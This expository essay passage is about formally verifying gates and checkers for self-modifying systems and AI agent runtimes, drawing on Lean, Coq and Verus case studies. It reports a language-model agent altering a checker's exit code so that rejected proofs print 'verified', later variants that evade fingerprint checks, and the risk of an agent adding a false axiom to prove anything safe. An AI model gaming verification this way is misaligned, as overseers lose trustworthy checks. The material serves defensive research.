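Amin's paper describes the design in five pages. The proofs are in separate Lean projects that she publishes on GitHub as namin. Two of these projects cover every level of the tower, in different ways.

namin's *lean-grey* models a tower in which each level has a rule for applying operators and a policy for admitting changes to that rule. A program can install modifications from a numbered list. Each modification consists of a guard, which selects certain calls, and a handler, which carries them out. For `multn`, the guard selects calls whose operator is a number.

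The main theorem, `eval_tower_conservative`, assumes a condition called `SafeEvolution`, which requires every policy in the tower, and every policy in a table from which programs can choose replacements, to be sound for *any* current rule. If this holds, running any program leaves a tower that conservatively extends the previous one, even if the program installs modifications at several levels. `SafeEvolution` still holds afterward, so the theorem also applies to the next program.

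The theorem applies to "any current rule", so it covers later changes as well as the first. A theorem about only the first installation would not cover the second, because a policy might be sound for changes to the original rule but not for changes to a rule that already includes `multn`.

*lean-grey* also contains a counterexample showing that the theorem would be false if the `SafeEvolution` condition were dropped. If the policy accepts everything, a program can install a modification that makes basic operations return 0. The project calls this result `safeEvolution_necessary`, but it does not show that every tower without `SafeEvolution` goes wrong.

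One of the project's tests illustrates the difference. It starts with a policy that rejects everything, replaces it with one that accepts everything, and installs `multn`. The expression `(2 3 4)` then evaluates to 24, as intended. Because the accept-everything policy is in the table, `SafeEvolution` fails and the theorem gives no assurance about the run. The result is harmless because `multn` is harmless, but the same policy would have admitted the destructive modification.

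The project also formalizes a policy that admits a modification if its guard never selects a call that the current rule already handles, so the modification cannot change an old result. *lean-grey* contains proofs that this kind of policy is sound and that `multn` meets the requirement for the standard rule. But for arbitrary guards, no program can always decide whether the two sets of calls overlap. A practical gate might instead check a finite list of sample calls, though namin notes that passing such a check does not prove the property for every call.

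### What *lean-emerald* proves

namin's *lean-emerald* is a later, simpler version of a project called lean-sage, with about 3,600 lines of code instead of 19,000. Here a modification is a function that replaces a level's `base-apply`, rather than a guard and a handler. The developer first packages the function with a proof that it conservatively extends the original `base-apply`, and Lean's kernel checks the proof. The gate receives a list of such approved records. When a program tries to install a function, the gate admits it only if it matches a record on the list. With an empty list, the gate rejects everything.

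The invariant is that, at every level, the current `base-apply` conservatively extends the original. The project's lemmas correspond closely to the parts of the induction:

| Part of the argument | Name in *lean-emerald* |
|---|---|
| The starting tower satisfies the invariant | `initTower_CEInvariant` |
| The gate admits only conservative extensions | `mkGate_admits_CE` |
| Installing an admitted function preserves the invariant | `setApplyAt_CEInvariant` |
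| Changing a level's stored policy preserves it | `setPolicyAt_CEInvariant` |
| Creating a new level preserves it | `materialize_CEInvariant` |
| Every reachable tower satisfies it | `jointInv` |

The last theorem, `jointInv`, holds for any list of approved records and any starting tower that satisfies the invariant. If a developer stops the system, adds a newly proved record to the list and continues from the same tower, the theorem applies again with the longer list because the tower still satisfies the invariant.

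Part 4 of the induction holds in this model because the evaluator sends every change to a level's `base-apply` or policy through the gate. The model also prevents a program from changing a wrapper's behavior indirectly after the gate has checked it. Suppose a wrapper multiplies every numeric result by a variable $k$, which is 1 during the check, so the wrapper changes nothing and passes. If a program could later set $k$ to 2, it would turn the wrapper into the forbidden doubling wrapper without installing anything. In *lean-emerald*, a function keeps its own copy of the values it uses, so later assignments cannot affect it.

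This choice also makes the proofs much shorter. According to namin, it eliminates two files from lean-sage, totaling about 9,400 lines. But *lean-emerald*'s theorem does not automatically apply to languages whose functions share changeable memory, as in many ordinary programming languages. *climber* describes lean-green, another project in the series, as changing a cell in shared memory, so a proof about that system has to deal with such indirect changes.

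### From single calls to whole programs

The invariant covers individual calls, but users run programs made of many nested calls. *lean-emerald* therefore has a second main theorem, `substrate_behavioral_CE`, which compares a modified tower that satisfies the invariant with a baseline tower that still uses the original `base-apply` at every level. By this theorem, if a program returns a value on the baseline tower, it returns the same value on the modified one.

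This theorem covers only programs without effects, which cannot install anything themselves, and it requires the variables available to the program to hold effect-free values too. It would be false without this restriction, because the baseline runs under a gate that accepts everything, while the modified tower runs under the proof-requiring gate with approved records. Consider a program that tries to install the doubling wrapper and then computes `(+ 1 2)`. The baseline admits the wrapper and returns 6. The modified tower correctly refuses it and returns 3.

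The theorem also guarantees nothing about programs that fail on the baseline. As stated, it does not limit how many extra steps the modified tower may take to reach the same value.

The two projects compare as follows:

| | *lean-grey* | *lean-emerald* |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted modification | A guard and handler from a numbered list | A function that matches an approved record |
| Condition on the starting tower | Every available policy is sound for any current rule | Every level's `base-apply` conservatively extends the original |
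| Result for the tower | Each run conservatively extends the tower it started from | Every reachable tower conservatively extends the original |
| Result for whole programs | None listed | Effect-free programs keep the values they had on the original tower |

*lean-emerald*'s invariant and *lean-grey*'s theorem also protect different things once the system has changed. Suppose a developer gives *lean-emerald* a second approved function, which adds numbers instead of multiplying them. If it replaces `multn`, then `(2 3 4)` changes from 24 to 9. Both functions conservatively extend the original, on which `(2 3 4)` failed, so the invariant still holds, but a user who relied on 24 gets a different answer. *lean-grey*'s theorem rules this out because it compares each new tower with the one before it. This stricter comparison also prevents developers from correcting an earlier extension that turns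 out to be wrong.

*lean-emerald* also returns to Wand's problem. One theorem shows that the identity function applied to 0 gives the same result as 0 on the starting tower, whichever gate is in use. A more general theorem shows that the choice of gate cannot affect the value of an effect-free expression. These results recover some ordinary reasoning about programs, but they do not show that two equal-valued expressions stay interchangeable after arbitrary admitted changes. Amin lists which equations survive gated reflection as an open problem.

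### What the smoke tests add

A smoke test is a quick check that a program works at all. *lean-emerald* has 23 smoke tests in eight scenes, and all of them pass, according to namin. The tests run effect-free programs on the original and modified towers and get matching values of 3, 9 and 42. They help show that the theorems apply to a system that can run programs. If the evaluator failed on every program, `substrate_behavioral_CE` would be true but useless, because the baseline would never return a value to preserve.

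Other tests serve as controls for the gate. The gate admits `multn` when it is on the approved list and refuses it when the list is empty. The tests also install `multn` and then the doubling wrapper under a gate that accepts everything, and `(2 3 4)` then evaluates to 48 and `(+ 1 2)` to 6. The doubling wrapper therefore works, so a broken installation command cannot explain why the results stay at 24 and 3 when the proof-requiring gate refuses the wrapper.

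The tests also run the evaluator, but only on a few examples, so they provide limited evidence that the executable program matches the definition in the theorems.

Neither project proves anything about a full-scale language. *lean-grey* allows only guards and handlers, while Black, the 1990s language that inspired it, allows arbitrary code at the higher levels. namin lists a more faithful treatment of how the levels connect as unfinished work. In *lean-emerald*, the behavioral theorem excludes programs that modify the tower while they run, which reflection exists to support. `jointInv` covers the towers these programs leave behind, but not the values they return.

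### Correct steps that never settle

An invariant describes states one at a time, so it may not limit how a system moves among them. namin's *defeater*, another Lean project in the series, shows this with a system that draws conclusions from general rules and lets exceptions override them. At each stage, the system uses its conclusions from the previous stage to determine which exceptions apply.

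One example is a standard puzzle about Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker and a Republican. Under one rule, Quakers are pacifists, and under another, Republicans are not. Each rule has an exception that applies when the system has reached the opposite conclusion. At stage 0, no exceptions apply, so the system reaches both conclusions. At stage 1, both exceptions apply, so it reaches neither. At stage 2, the exceptions no longer apply, so it reaches both conclusions again. A Lean proof shows that this alternation continues forever, even though the gate admits nothing new after stage 0.

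*defeater* also has a soundness theorem for each stage, which applies if the rules still in force are true of the world. That condition fails at every even stage here, because both rules are in force and they cannot both be true of Nixon, so the theorem, though correct, guarantees nothing about those stages. namin also proves that the condition holds if every false rule has an active exception against it, but no exception is active at the even stages.

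If the conclusions controlled a valve, the valve could open and close indefinitely without any new modification, and an invariant such as "the pressure stays below the limit" might still hold throughout. To rule out this alternation, the developer would have to prove a property of whole sequences, for example that the valve eventually stays in one position once modifications stop. *defeater* proves such a property for a simpler version, in which exceptions depend only on the facts supplied and not on earlier conclusions. In that version, the conclusions stop changing once the system stops receiving new facts or exceptions.

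## From a verified model to the program that runs

The *lean-grey* and *lean-emerald* theorems are about interpreters that namin defined inside Lean. A developer who wanted the same guarantee for a deployed agent would run a different program, perhaps several thousand lines of Python on an ordinary operating system. A theorem about a model covers that program only if the model can do everything the program can do.

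### Refinement

A trace is the sequence of visible events in one run of a system. Let $\mathrm{Tr}(P)$ be the set of all traces that the program $P$ can produce, and $\mathrm{Tr}(M)$ the same set for the model $M$. The program refines the model if

$$\mathrm{Tr}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(M).$$

If no trace in $\mathrm{Tr}(M)$ contains a violation, then no trace in $\mathrm{Tr}(P)$ does either, because every trace of the program is also a trace of the model. This argument fails if the program has even one trace that the model lacks. Suppose the model installs a candidate only after the gate admits it, but the program also reloads its code from a file after a crash, and that file may still contain a rejected candidate. The run "reject, crash, load the rejected candidate" is then a trace of the program but not of the model, so the program is unsafe even though the theorem about the model is still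 true.

A program refines a model if the model allows every run of the program. The model may also allow runs that the program never produces, for example by leaving the order of two events open. Refinement doesn't guarantee that the program is useful, since a program that stops immediately refines most models.

Nobody can list all the traces of a realistic program, so a proof of refinement usually compares states. The prover defines which program states correspond to which model states and shows that the two starting states correspond. The prover then shows that whenever the program takes a step from a state that corresponds to a model state, the model can take zero or more steps that produce the same visible events and end in a corresponding state. By induction, every trace of the program is a trace of the model. The model must be allowed to take zero steps because the program may execute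 hundreds of instructions for one event in the model, such as "install the candidate".

The definition also depends on which events count as visible. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs*, by Yuan Si and Jialu Zhang, specifies these with a "lens". If a tool deletes a comment from a Scratch project, a player sees no difference, so the new version refines the old one under the "player" lens. The new version does not refine the old one under the "debug" lens, because someone who opens the project in the editor can see that the comment is gone.

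### Every state of a small model

Soni's model of an agent runtime represents time steps, verdicts, tokens, the component that carries out actions, and a supervisor that can pause or stop an agent. Its main rule, INV-1, requires every action to have an unexpired token that came from an "allow" verdict in the same time step. Two further rules prevent a paused or stopped agent from doing anything in later time steps and limit each token to one use.

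The search began at the model's starting state, followed every allowed step, and repeated this from each new state until it had visited all 291 reachable states. All three rules held throughout. This is a form of bounded model checking, in which a program examines every case within a stated limit on size or length.

Besides the model with a deliberate bypass, Soni tested the search on a model that accepts the same token twice and one in which an agent can act after the supervisor has stopped it. The search found violations after 5 and 8 steps. These are the shortest possible counterexamples because the search examines shorter runs first. The faulty models are part of the regular test suite, so a later change that made the search approve everything would fail a test. These positive controls don't show that the verified model represents every fault the real code could have.

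The search covered every state within its limits, 291 in all, so the rule of three, which is for samples, does not apply. But the result does not prove anything about larger systems. Suppose that both the code and the model number their tokens from 0 to 255 and then start again at 0. The 257th token has the same number as the first, so an old token could authorize a new action. An exhaustive search limited to three tokens, or even 200, would never reach this fault. Small models are still worth checking because many design errors appear in short runs, as the bypass did after four steps.

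An inductive proof would remove the limit, because it would cover states with any number of agents and tokens. INV-1 is too weak to serve as the invariant by itself. It holds in a state where every past action had a proper token but a forged token is now in circulation, and the next step can break it. The exhaustive search never visits such a state if no run leads to it. An induction has no list of reachable states, so the invariant has to exclude forged tokens explicitly, for example by requiring that every token in circulation came from an "allow" verdict. Finding these extra conditions is often most of the work. In the numbering example, the proof would fail at the step that issues a token, because the new number might match an old one, and this would show the developer where the fault is.

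Soni lists inductive verification as future work. He also leaves the learned part of the system out of the model. A scoring function estimates the risk of each proposed action, and the control component bases its verdict on this score. If the function gives a dangerous action a low score, the action gets a valid token and INV-1 still holds.

The same paper exhaustively checks a model of a gate for self-improvement. The model has 72 possible inputs, and for all of them the gate admits a candidate only for a strict, verified gain that has passed adversarial tests. The model takes "verified gain" as an input, so it does not cover mistakes in measuring the gain. In a run on real hardware, the gate rejected two bad candidates, one that lowered accuracy and one that only raised the system's reported confidence. Two correct rejections are compatible with a false-admit rate as high as 78%.

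### Comparing traces with the model

Soni connects the model to the running code by replaying recorded traces. The runtime logs its events, and a program checks whether the model allows the same sequence. If the model has no matching step, the automated build fails, and the developer has to correct either the code or the model. This tests $\mathrm{Tr}(P) \subseteq \mathrm{Tr}(M)$ directly, one trace at a time.

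The million traces that passed this comparison were synthetic and, by Soni's description, legal. They show that the model allows ordinary behavior. They were unlikely to reveal a bypass in the code, because a generator of legal traces does not produce bypasses. The model did reject one bypass trace that Soni wrote by hand, which shows that a trace can fail the comparison. Traces from the real runtime under attack would test refinement better than another million legal ones.

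If the control component writes the log, an action that bypasses that component may leave no record, and the remaining trace will look legal. A developer can reduce this risk by recording events at the point where actions leave the system. Soni's runtime also has monitors that check the rules during operation, but they can miss a violation because they check only a sample of events.

### A sound model and eight false admits

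The Scratch system CertiBlock shows what can go wrong when a correct theorem and a deployed checker are separate pieces of work. Its optimizer proposes simplifications of a project, and its checker admits one only after recomputing the conditions that make it safe.

For example, a script might move a character to the center of the screen, change its costume and then move it somewhere else. Scratch draws a new frame only when a script pauses. Without a pause between the two moves, the player never sees the character at the center, and the optimizer can delete the first move. The deletion is wrong if the character is drawing a line as it moves, if a clone copies its position, or if another block reads the position in between. A Lean theorem shows that if the script does not pause and nothing observes the first value before the second replaces it, the shortened program refines the original under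 the player lens.

The checker that makes the decisions consists of 9,921 lines of Python. Si and Zhang also wrote its two central decision procedures in Lean and proved them sound, but no proof connects those versions to the Python. The checker handles six types of simplification, and its 274 tests all passed. The audit then found eight false admits, each of which the auditors reproduced on the real Scratch virtual machine:

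| Type of simplification | Covered by a Lean theorem? | What the checker overlooked | False admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing unused costumes and other assets | No | Scripts that read a costume's number | 4 |
| Removing code that never runs | No | How far the removed code reaches; the timing of messages | 2 |
| Removing overwritten changes to a character's appearance or position | Yes | A setting relative to the old value; a sound block that pauses the script | 2 |

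In one case, the checker allowed the removal of an unused costume that came before the character's current one in the list. The character looked the same afterward, but its costume number fell by one, and a second character was displaying that number. The tests for this type of simplification covered the character's appearance but did not include a second character that reads the number.

Six of the eight false admits involved types of simplification that had no Lean theorem. The other two were failures of refinement. The theorem and its proof were correct, but the theorem requires that the script not pause between the two changes, and the Python code did not recognize that a certain sound block causes a pause. A gate that behaved like the model would have rejected that candidate.

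### What the 4,278 variants tested

The repaired checker rejected 4,278 adversarial variants, but these test a different part of the checker from the one that failed. The rejections would give a 95% upper bound of 0.07% on its false-admit rate if the variants were independent draws from the unsafe candidates it will check.

Each variant combined a simplification that the optimizer had proposed with a second, undeclared change, such as a different number or a deleted block. The checker compares the two versions of the project and must reject any difference beyond the declared one, so all 4,278 variants test this comparison. The eight false admits happened for a different reason. The checker overlooked ways a player could notice the declared change, so even the unrepaired checker might well have rejected all 4,278 variants.

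Another experiment is closer to the original fault. Si and Zhang built a remover that deletes overwritten changes without considering pauses, drawn lines or clones. It proposed 79 deletions on 300 public projects and 177 on 400 student projects. When they ran the projects before and after, 18 of the 79 and 33 of the 177 changed what the player would see, and the checker rejected all 51. If these were independent trials, the 95% bound would be 5.7%, about 80 times as high as the bound from the larger campaign. It would also apply only to this type of simplification, not to the costume numbers behind half of the false admits.

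Si and Zhang also ran the real virtual machine before and after each simplification that the checker admitted on the 300 projects. They added some artificial examples for one type of simplification that never occurred naturally. They found no visible difference in 388 cases and could not decide another six because the original projects behaved differently from run to run. Each comparison lasted 240 scheduler steps, with one random seed and an empty answer to every question the project asked. A difference that appears only later in a game or only after a particular answer would not show up.

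The repairs closed eight known holes, and each now has a regression test. Si and Zhang have not proved that the Python code refines the Lean model, and they leave that proof to future work. namin's lean-green has a similar gap in its unverified runner.

### A checker designed for proof

Google faced the same problem with Native Client, a service that let its Chrome browser run machine code from websites. Before Chrome ran a program, a checker had to establish that the program would read and write only its own memory, make no system calls, and enter the browser only at approved points. Participants in a Google contest showed that early versions of the checker had exploitable bugs.

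In *RockSalt* (2012), Morrisett, Tan and colleagues describe a replacement that they verified in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They had first hoped to prove Google's own checker correct, but according to their slides, *Verified Software Based Fault Isolation*, this was "too hard", so they wrote a checker whose structure suited a proof. Google's checker had about 600 statements and mixed the code that decoded instructions with the code that enforced the rules. RockSalt has about 80 lines of Coq, plus automatically generated tables that describe which byte patterns it allows.

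The main difficulty is that x86 instructions vary in length. If a program jumps into the middle of an instruction, the processor reads the remaining bytes as a different instruction, which the checker may never have examined. Native Client therefore restricts jumps to destinations computed at run time. The instruction just before such a jump must round the destination to a multiple of 32, and every 32nd byte of the program must begin an instruction. The checker also confirms that every jump to a fixed destination lands at the start of an instruction, and that none skips the rounding step by landing directly on a computed jump.

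The theorem states that if the checker accepts a program, running it in a suitable environment never breaks the sandbox rules. The proof uses the invariant that the memory boundaries and the program's code are unchanged and the next instruction begins at a point that the checker examined. This invariant fails after a rounding instruction, because the computed jump that follows is not an approved starting point. Morrisett and colleagues therefore prove that the invariant always holds again after one or two instructions, and that the boundaries and the code stay intact in between.

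Two links between this proof and a real computer depend on testing. One is the checker's translation from Coq into C, which the team did by hand so that the browser would not need another language's compiler and runtime. They compared the C version, which is fewer than 100 lines, with Google's checker on more than 2,000 generated programs, and the results always matched. But Native Client's own compiler had produced those programs, so presumably nearly all of them were safe. The evidence that the C version rejects unsafe code comes mainly from unsafe programs that the team wrote by hand.

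The other link is the model of the processor. Morrisett and colleagues compared it with a real chip on more than 10 million executed instructions, which took about 60 hours. These runs missed a one-bit error that made the encodings of two instructions overlap, because compilers rarely use the affected encoding. The team found the error when they failed to prove that no sequence of bytes has two meanings. They also tested the model on random byte sequences, which exercise rare encodings better than compiled programs do.

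RockSalt, the verified checker, was faster than Google's on a generated program of about 200,000 lines, taking 0.24 seconds against 0.90, although it did not support floating-point arithmetic. Verifying it took about 10,000 lines of proofs on top of 5,000 lines of definitions. *The Effect of Instruction Padding on SFI Overhead* (2018) describes a modified checker of this kind, also with a correctness proof in Coq. It reports that Google began phasing out Native Client in most of Chrome in 2017 in favor of WebAssembly, which works better across browsers.

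### From input bytes to the printed verdict

*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) narrows the gap between the verified model and the running program at both ends of a checker. The checker examines answers from SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that satisfy a set of logical conditions. Anyone can check the values a solver finds, but when it reports that none exist, it also writes a proof, because there are no values to check. A false admit here means that the checker accepts a proof that the conditions can't be satisfied when they can.

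Language-model agents wrote all the code and proofs, and a person reviewed the specifications. For each proof format, the agents first wrote a specification and a simple checker in the proof assistant Isabelle. In most cases they then wrote a faster checker in Rust and verified it with Verus, which works on Rust source code. The compiler therefore receives the verified code itself, with no hand translation like RockSalt's. The Verus specification copies the Isabelle definitions line by line, but reviews and tests, rather than a proof, support the match.

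For SAT proofs, the theorem about the Rust checker begins with the input file. If $b$ is the sequence of bytes in the file, then

$$\text{accepted} \;\Longrightarrow\; \text{there is an } f \text{ with } \mathrm{parse}(b) = f \text{ and } f \text{ unsatisfiable}.$$

The function $\mathrm{parse}$ turns bytes into a formula. Including it in the theorem prevents errors like one that Philipp found in drat-trim, a widely used unverified checker. Drat-trim treats a number with a leading zero as octal, so it reads −010 as −8. If a file requires variable 8 to be true and variable 10 to be false, with the 10 written as 010, drat-trim reads it as requiring variable 8 to be both true and false. It then accepts a proof that the file's conditions cannot be satisfied, although they are easy to satisfy.

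The bytes a checker reads can also encode the wrong problem. Another solver, Sundance, ignored commands that withdraw earlier conditions. It produced a correct proof that the full list of conditions, including the withdrawn ones, had no solution. Philipp's verified checker accepted this proof without violating its theorem, because the formula it received was unsatisfiable. To prevent this, a checker has to read the user's original file and confirm that the proof refers to the conditions still in force, as Philipp's checkers for a richer class of solvers do.

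Philipp tested the output end with mutation testing, which makes small deliberate changes to a program and checks whether verification then fails. An early version of the checker established the correct result internally, then called one of several functions to print the verdict and exit. When a mutation swapped these calls, Verus still verified the program, even though it now printed "verified" for every proof it rejected. The theorem covered the internal result but not the message shown to the user. All six hand-written mutations to the verdict-printing code passed verification.

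The repair adds a precondition to the function that prints "verified", so the program may call it only where Verus can prove that the input is unsatisfiable. Verus has no such proof in the rejecting branch, so verification now fails if the calls are swapped. Each exit function is also formally specified never to return, so deleting an exit call makes verification fail too. Verification then caught all 23 mutations of this kind across three checkers, including the original six.

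The proof still does not cover the code inside the exit functions. In a later exercise, one agent wrote a change that let an environment setting replace the printed message. The changed program passed verification and the tests, and with that setting it printed "s VERIFIED" for a rejected proof. Philipp first blocked such changes by comparing the body of each exit function with a stored fingerprint. Two new variants avoided this check, one by changing a helper function and the other by weakening the condition for calling the accepting exit. He then fingerprinted whole files. The attacks in the final catalog no longer succeed, but Philipp notes that he designed the fixes for those attacks, so the result is not evidence about the next variant.

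The equivalent step in a self-modifying system is installation. A gate may compute "reject" correctly and still be useless if the installer reads a different variable or treats a missing verdict as permission. A theorem about the gate's decision has to extend to the call that installs the candidate.

### Where the bugs were in verified systems

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three systems that already had machine-checked proofs. IronFleet and Verdi keep identical copies of a service on several servers, and Chapar is a replicated data store. The team read the code and tested the systems for more than eight months and found 16 bugs:

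| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code that connects the verified part to the network, disk and operating system | 11 |
| Verification tools | 3 |
| Specifications | 2 |
| Verified protocols | 0 |

Nine of the 11 bugs in the connecting code caused servers to crash or hang. Some of the others gave users wrong data, as in this run of Chapar:

1. Client A sets a value to "NA" and then changes it to "Request".
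2. Client B reads "Request" and stores "Reply" under another name.
3. The network delivers A's first update a second time. A server applies it again, which changes "Request" back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" and then "NA".

Chapar is meant to guarantee causal consistency, which means that a client who sees an effect can also see its cause. For example, a client who sees a reply should also be able to see the request it answers. The algorithm that Chapar implements assumes a reliable network, but its servers communicated through UDP, which can deliver a message twice or not at all. A client in the real system can therefore see the reply without the request, which cannot happen in the model.

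Another bug was in code that Coq had generated from a verified definition. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on the leading server called itself so many times that the server ran out of stack memory and crashed. The definition was mathematically correct, but the model puts no limit on how many times a function can call itself. Generating code from a verified definition avoids the errors of hand translation, but the code can still fail when the real machine runs out of memory.

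Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the three verified research prototypes, though they searched for them specifically and confirmed that mature unverified systems contain many. This is good evidence that the proofs were worth the effort, although the search could have missed something. They also found no bugs in the connecting code of IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, but three systems are too few to establish a trend.

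The results also suggest that once a proof exists, tests are most useful for the code that connects the verified program to its surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues built tools that run this connecting code separately from the verified code and disrupt its surroundings, for example by duplicating messages, interrupting disk writes and returning operating system errors. The tools detected 13 of the 16 bugs and missed only one in the connecting code, the stack overflow. They were tested on the bugs that inspired them, so the result does not measure how many new bugs they would find.

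In a gate for self-modification, the equivalent tests would target the code that reads a candidate, installs it and recovers after a crash. In one of Verdi's bugs, the server erased the old snapshot of its data before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two operations destroyed data. Similarly, an updater that erases the current version before it finishes writing an admitted candidate can lose both in a crash, even if the gate's decision was correct and its proof is flawless.

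## What the theorem says and what it trusts

A program that matches its model exactly can still be unsafe if its theorem is true but describes the wrong property, or if the checker accepted a faulty proof. Kang and Kim argue that a safety proof moves the remaining risk to other places without removing it completely. Those places belong to the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proved guarantee to hold in the world, including the specification, the axioms and the proof kernel.

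### Specifications that too many programs satisfy

Suppose a function $\mathrm{allow}(u, f)$ decides whether user $u$ may delete file $f$. The developer wants to stop guests from deleting protected files but writes

$$\text{for every } u, f:\quad \mathrm{guest}(u) \text{ and } \mathrm{admin}(u) \;\Longrightarrow\; \mathrm{allow}(u, f) = \text{no}.$$

If no user is ever both a guest and an administrator, this specification is vacuous because its condition never applies. Even a function that always returns "yes" satisfies it, and the kernel would correctly accept the proof.

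Replacing $\mathrm{admin}(u)$ with $\mathrm{protected}(f)$ rules out the function that always answers "yes". The specification may still be too weak because it covers only deletion, so a guest could overwrite a protected file with an empty one.

Vacuity is harder to notice when it comes from the model of the system. In *TLA-Verus*, Strelbytska, Mészáros and colleagues (2026) translated models of real systems from TLA+, a language for describing distributed systems, into Verus. Language-model agents then tried to prove properties of them. One model described how a group of servers elects a leader. The property, called Agreement, was that two servers never lead in the same term. The proving agent first claimed that Agreement was false and gave a ten-step run that ended with two leaders. A reviewing agent found that the first step could never happen, because it required the new set of messages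 to equal two different sets.

The proving agent then proved Agreement, but only because a similar contradiction stops any server from standing for election when there are two or more servers. No leader is ever elected in such a group, so it can't have two leaders. The model also included a requirement that a leader eventually emerge, which every run with three or more servers violates. Like the gate that rejects everything, this model satisfies its safety property by doing nothing useful. Developers can catch such cases by also checking that the behavior they want can occur.

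Strelbytska and colleagues removed translations so trivial that Verus could prove them without help. These were 145 of the 6,070 translations by a conventional program and 1,235 of the 13,608 properties that a language-model translator classified as provable. Agreement needed a proof with its own invariant, so this filter would presumably have missed it.

### SWE-Proof's checks on specifications

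*SWE-Proof* provides specifications for all 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified. In one issue, the plotting library Matplotlib cut off part of a histogram because it computed the plot's boundaries from too few points. The specification requires the bounding box to contain every point. It also requires each side of the box to touch at least one point, which rules out boxes that are too large.

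An agent that can see the known repair writes each specification, along with a reference implementation in the verifier's language. The specification must then pass several checks. The first result below covers SWE-bench Verified, and the others also include a second collection, SWE-bench Pro.

| Check | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Try to verify the original, faulty code | All 1,709 faulty versions failed |
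| Mutation | Make one small change to the reference implementation and try to verify it | The verifier rejected 25,163 of 25,457 altered versions (98.85%) |
| Conformance | Compare the reference implementation with the real repaired function | No disagreement on 187.9 million inputs |
| Falsification | Verify implementations that auditors wrote and labeled correct or faulty | All 23,482 received the expected verdict |

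Discrimination and mutation mainly detect specifications that are too weak. Falsification also detects ones that are too strong, because a correct implementation must pass. Conformance tests whether the reference implementation behaves like the repository's code.

The mutation check let 211 altered versions, or mutants, through. Some may be harmless, for example if they change a value that the specification deliberately leaves open, so *SWE-Proof* requires each specification to reject only 80% of its mutants. But even a score of 100% would not show that the specification covers the whole task, because mutations change only the functions that someone chose to model.

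Specifications had to pass every check to be included, and those that failed were revised until they passed. The 23,482 correct verdicts therefore do not give an error rate for new specifications, just as rerunning a gate on its own test gives no bound on $\delta$. The conformance check averages about 90,000 inputs per comparison, so if the inputs were random, it would have about 1 chance in 48,000 of finding one bad input among $2^{32}$. About two thirds of the comparisons used a Python translation of the reference implementation, which *SWE-Proof* identifies as the weakest part of its guarantee.

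### Writing the specification without the answer

In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote specifications without seeing the known repairs, and only 56% passed an audit by three language models. Most of the failures were omissions, with 42.5% of all specifications leaving out part of the behavior that the issue required. At most 3.9% allowed faulty code in the functions they covered. The 56% figure is an estimate because the auditors can make mistakes.

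These omissions affected the repairs. Without a specification, the model resolved 85.0% of the issues. When it wrote its own specification and verified its code against it, it resolved 83.8% to 85.6%, depending on the verifier. With the supplied specification, it resolved an average of 95.1%. The model could usually write code and a proof to match a specification, but it had more trouble deciding what the specification should cover.

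*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) also identifies specification as the bottleneck. It reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety for language-model agents. On one benchmark, models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8% to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. The survey rates the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of its nine main claims, each of which rests on one or two studies in narrow fields. The percentages may therefore not apply to other tasks, but *SWE-Proof* found a similar problem in ordinary software repairs.

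False statements are often easier to notice than weak ones. *AI4SLT* (2026) describes a Lean library for the theory of machine learning in which three incorrect statements survived several rounds of review by an AI agent. One used a rectangle as an upper bound on the area under a curve that could rise above it. The agent kept leaving the proofs unfinished and proposing larger and larger rewrites, until a person found counterexamples. A weak statement doesn't cause this difficulty, because it is usually easier to prove than the right one. *AI4SLT* recommends that a person review every statement before anyone tries to prove it.

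### Placeholders, axioms and outside code

Proof tools let developers leave some things unproved. A placeholder marks a step to finish later. An axiom states a fact that the tool accepts without proof, such as how a piece of hardware behaves. A developer can also mark a function as external code, and the verifier then accepts its stated behavior without examining its body.

All three have legitimate uses. *SWE-Proof* uses axioms to describe existing functions that a repair calls but does not change. Its developers checked these axioms against 25.7 million observations of the real functions and found no violations. But a single false axiom can make every theorem worthless, because any statement follows from a contradiction. An agent that adds "0 = 1" as an axiom can prove that any candidate is safe.

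Strelbytska and colleagues therefore check each submission with two programs. The first compares it with the original task to confirm that the system model and the theorem haven't changed. The second rejects any new placeholder, assumption, axiom or external function, but allows those already in the task. It also looks for disguised versions, such as a placeholder command imported under another name or an assumption hidden inside a macro (shorthand that expands into code). The agent cannot merge its own work, because the checks run under a separate account that controls the repository.

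An axiom audit in Lean lists every axiom that a proof depends on, including those used by its lemmas, and compares the list with a permitted set. This catches the placeholder `sorry`, which Lean records as an axiom, and `native_decide`, a command that proves a statement by running compiled code. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) notes that `native_decide` extends the trusted base from the kernel to the whole compiler. The paper also reports that compiler bugs, and instructions that replace a function's compiled code, have led to proofs of false statements.

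Code outside the kernel has caused other failures. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a nonsensical proof that Lean 4.33.1 marked as correct. The proof exploited a fault in a low-level function that extracts part of a string.

An audit can also be unreliable if it uses Lean's ordinary command for printing axioms, which Rute (2025) warns is part of the user interface and may have bugs. He recommends comparing each submitted proof with a reference statement written by someone else, because auditing the axioms does not show that the submission proves the right theorem.

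### Replaying a proof through the kernel

Sometimes a proof appears to succeed without reaching the kernel. Before Lean 4.20.0, a bug let the `apply?` command report success when the kernel had not accepted any theorem. *NanoProof* (2026) describes a similar fault in Lean REPL, a tool that lets other programs send proof steps to Lean. The tool accepted some incorrect proofs because it did not send certain steps to the kernel. An update made it check the whole proof after each step, but it then rejected some correct proofs that split into separate branches. *NanoProof* checks every finished proof directly in Lean.

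A replay guards against such faults by sending every definition and proof to a fresh kernel, without relying on earlier results. Comparator, a checker from the organization that develops Lean, combines a replay with an axiom audit and a comparison of statements. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, use it to judge whether AI systems have solved open mathematical problems. It receives a trusted statement and an untrusted submission, and compiles each in an isolated environment, since a Lean file can run arbitrary code during compilation. It then applies the checks in this table:

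| How a false claim might get through | Comparator's check |
|---|---|
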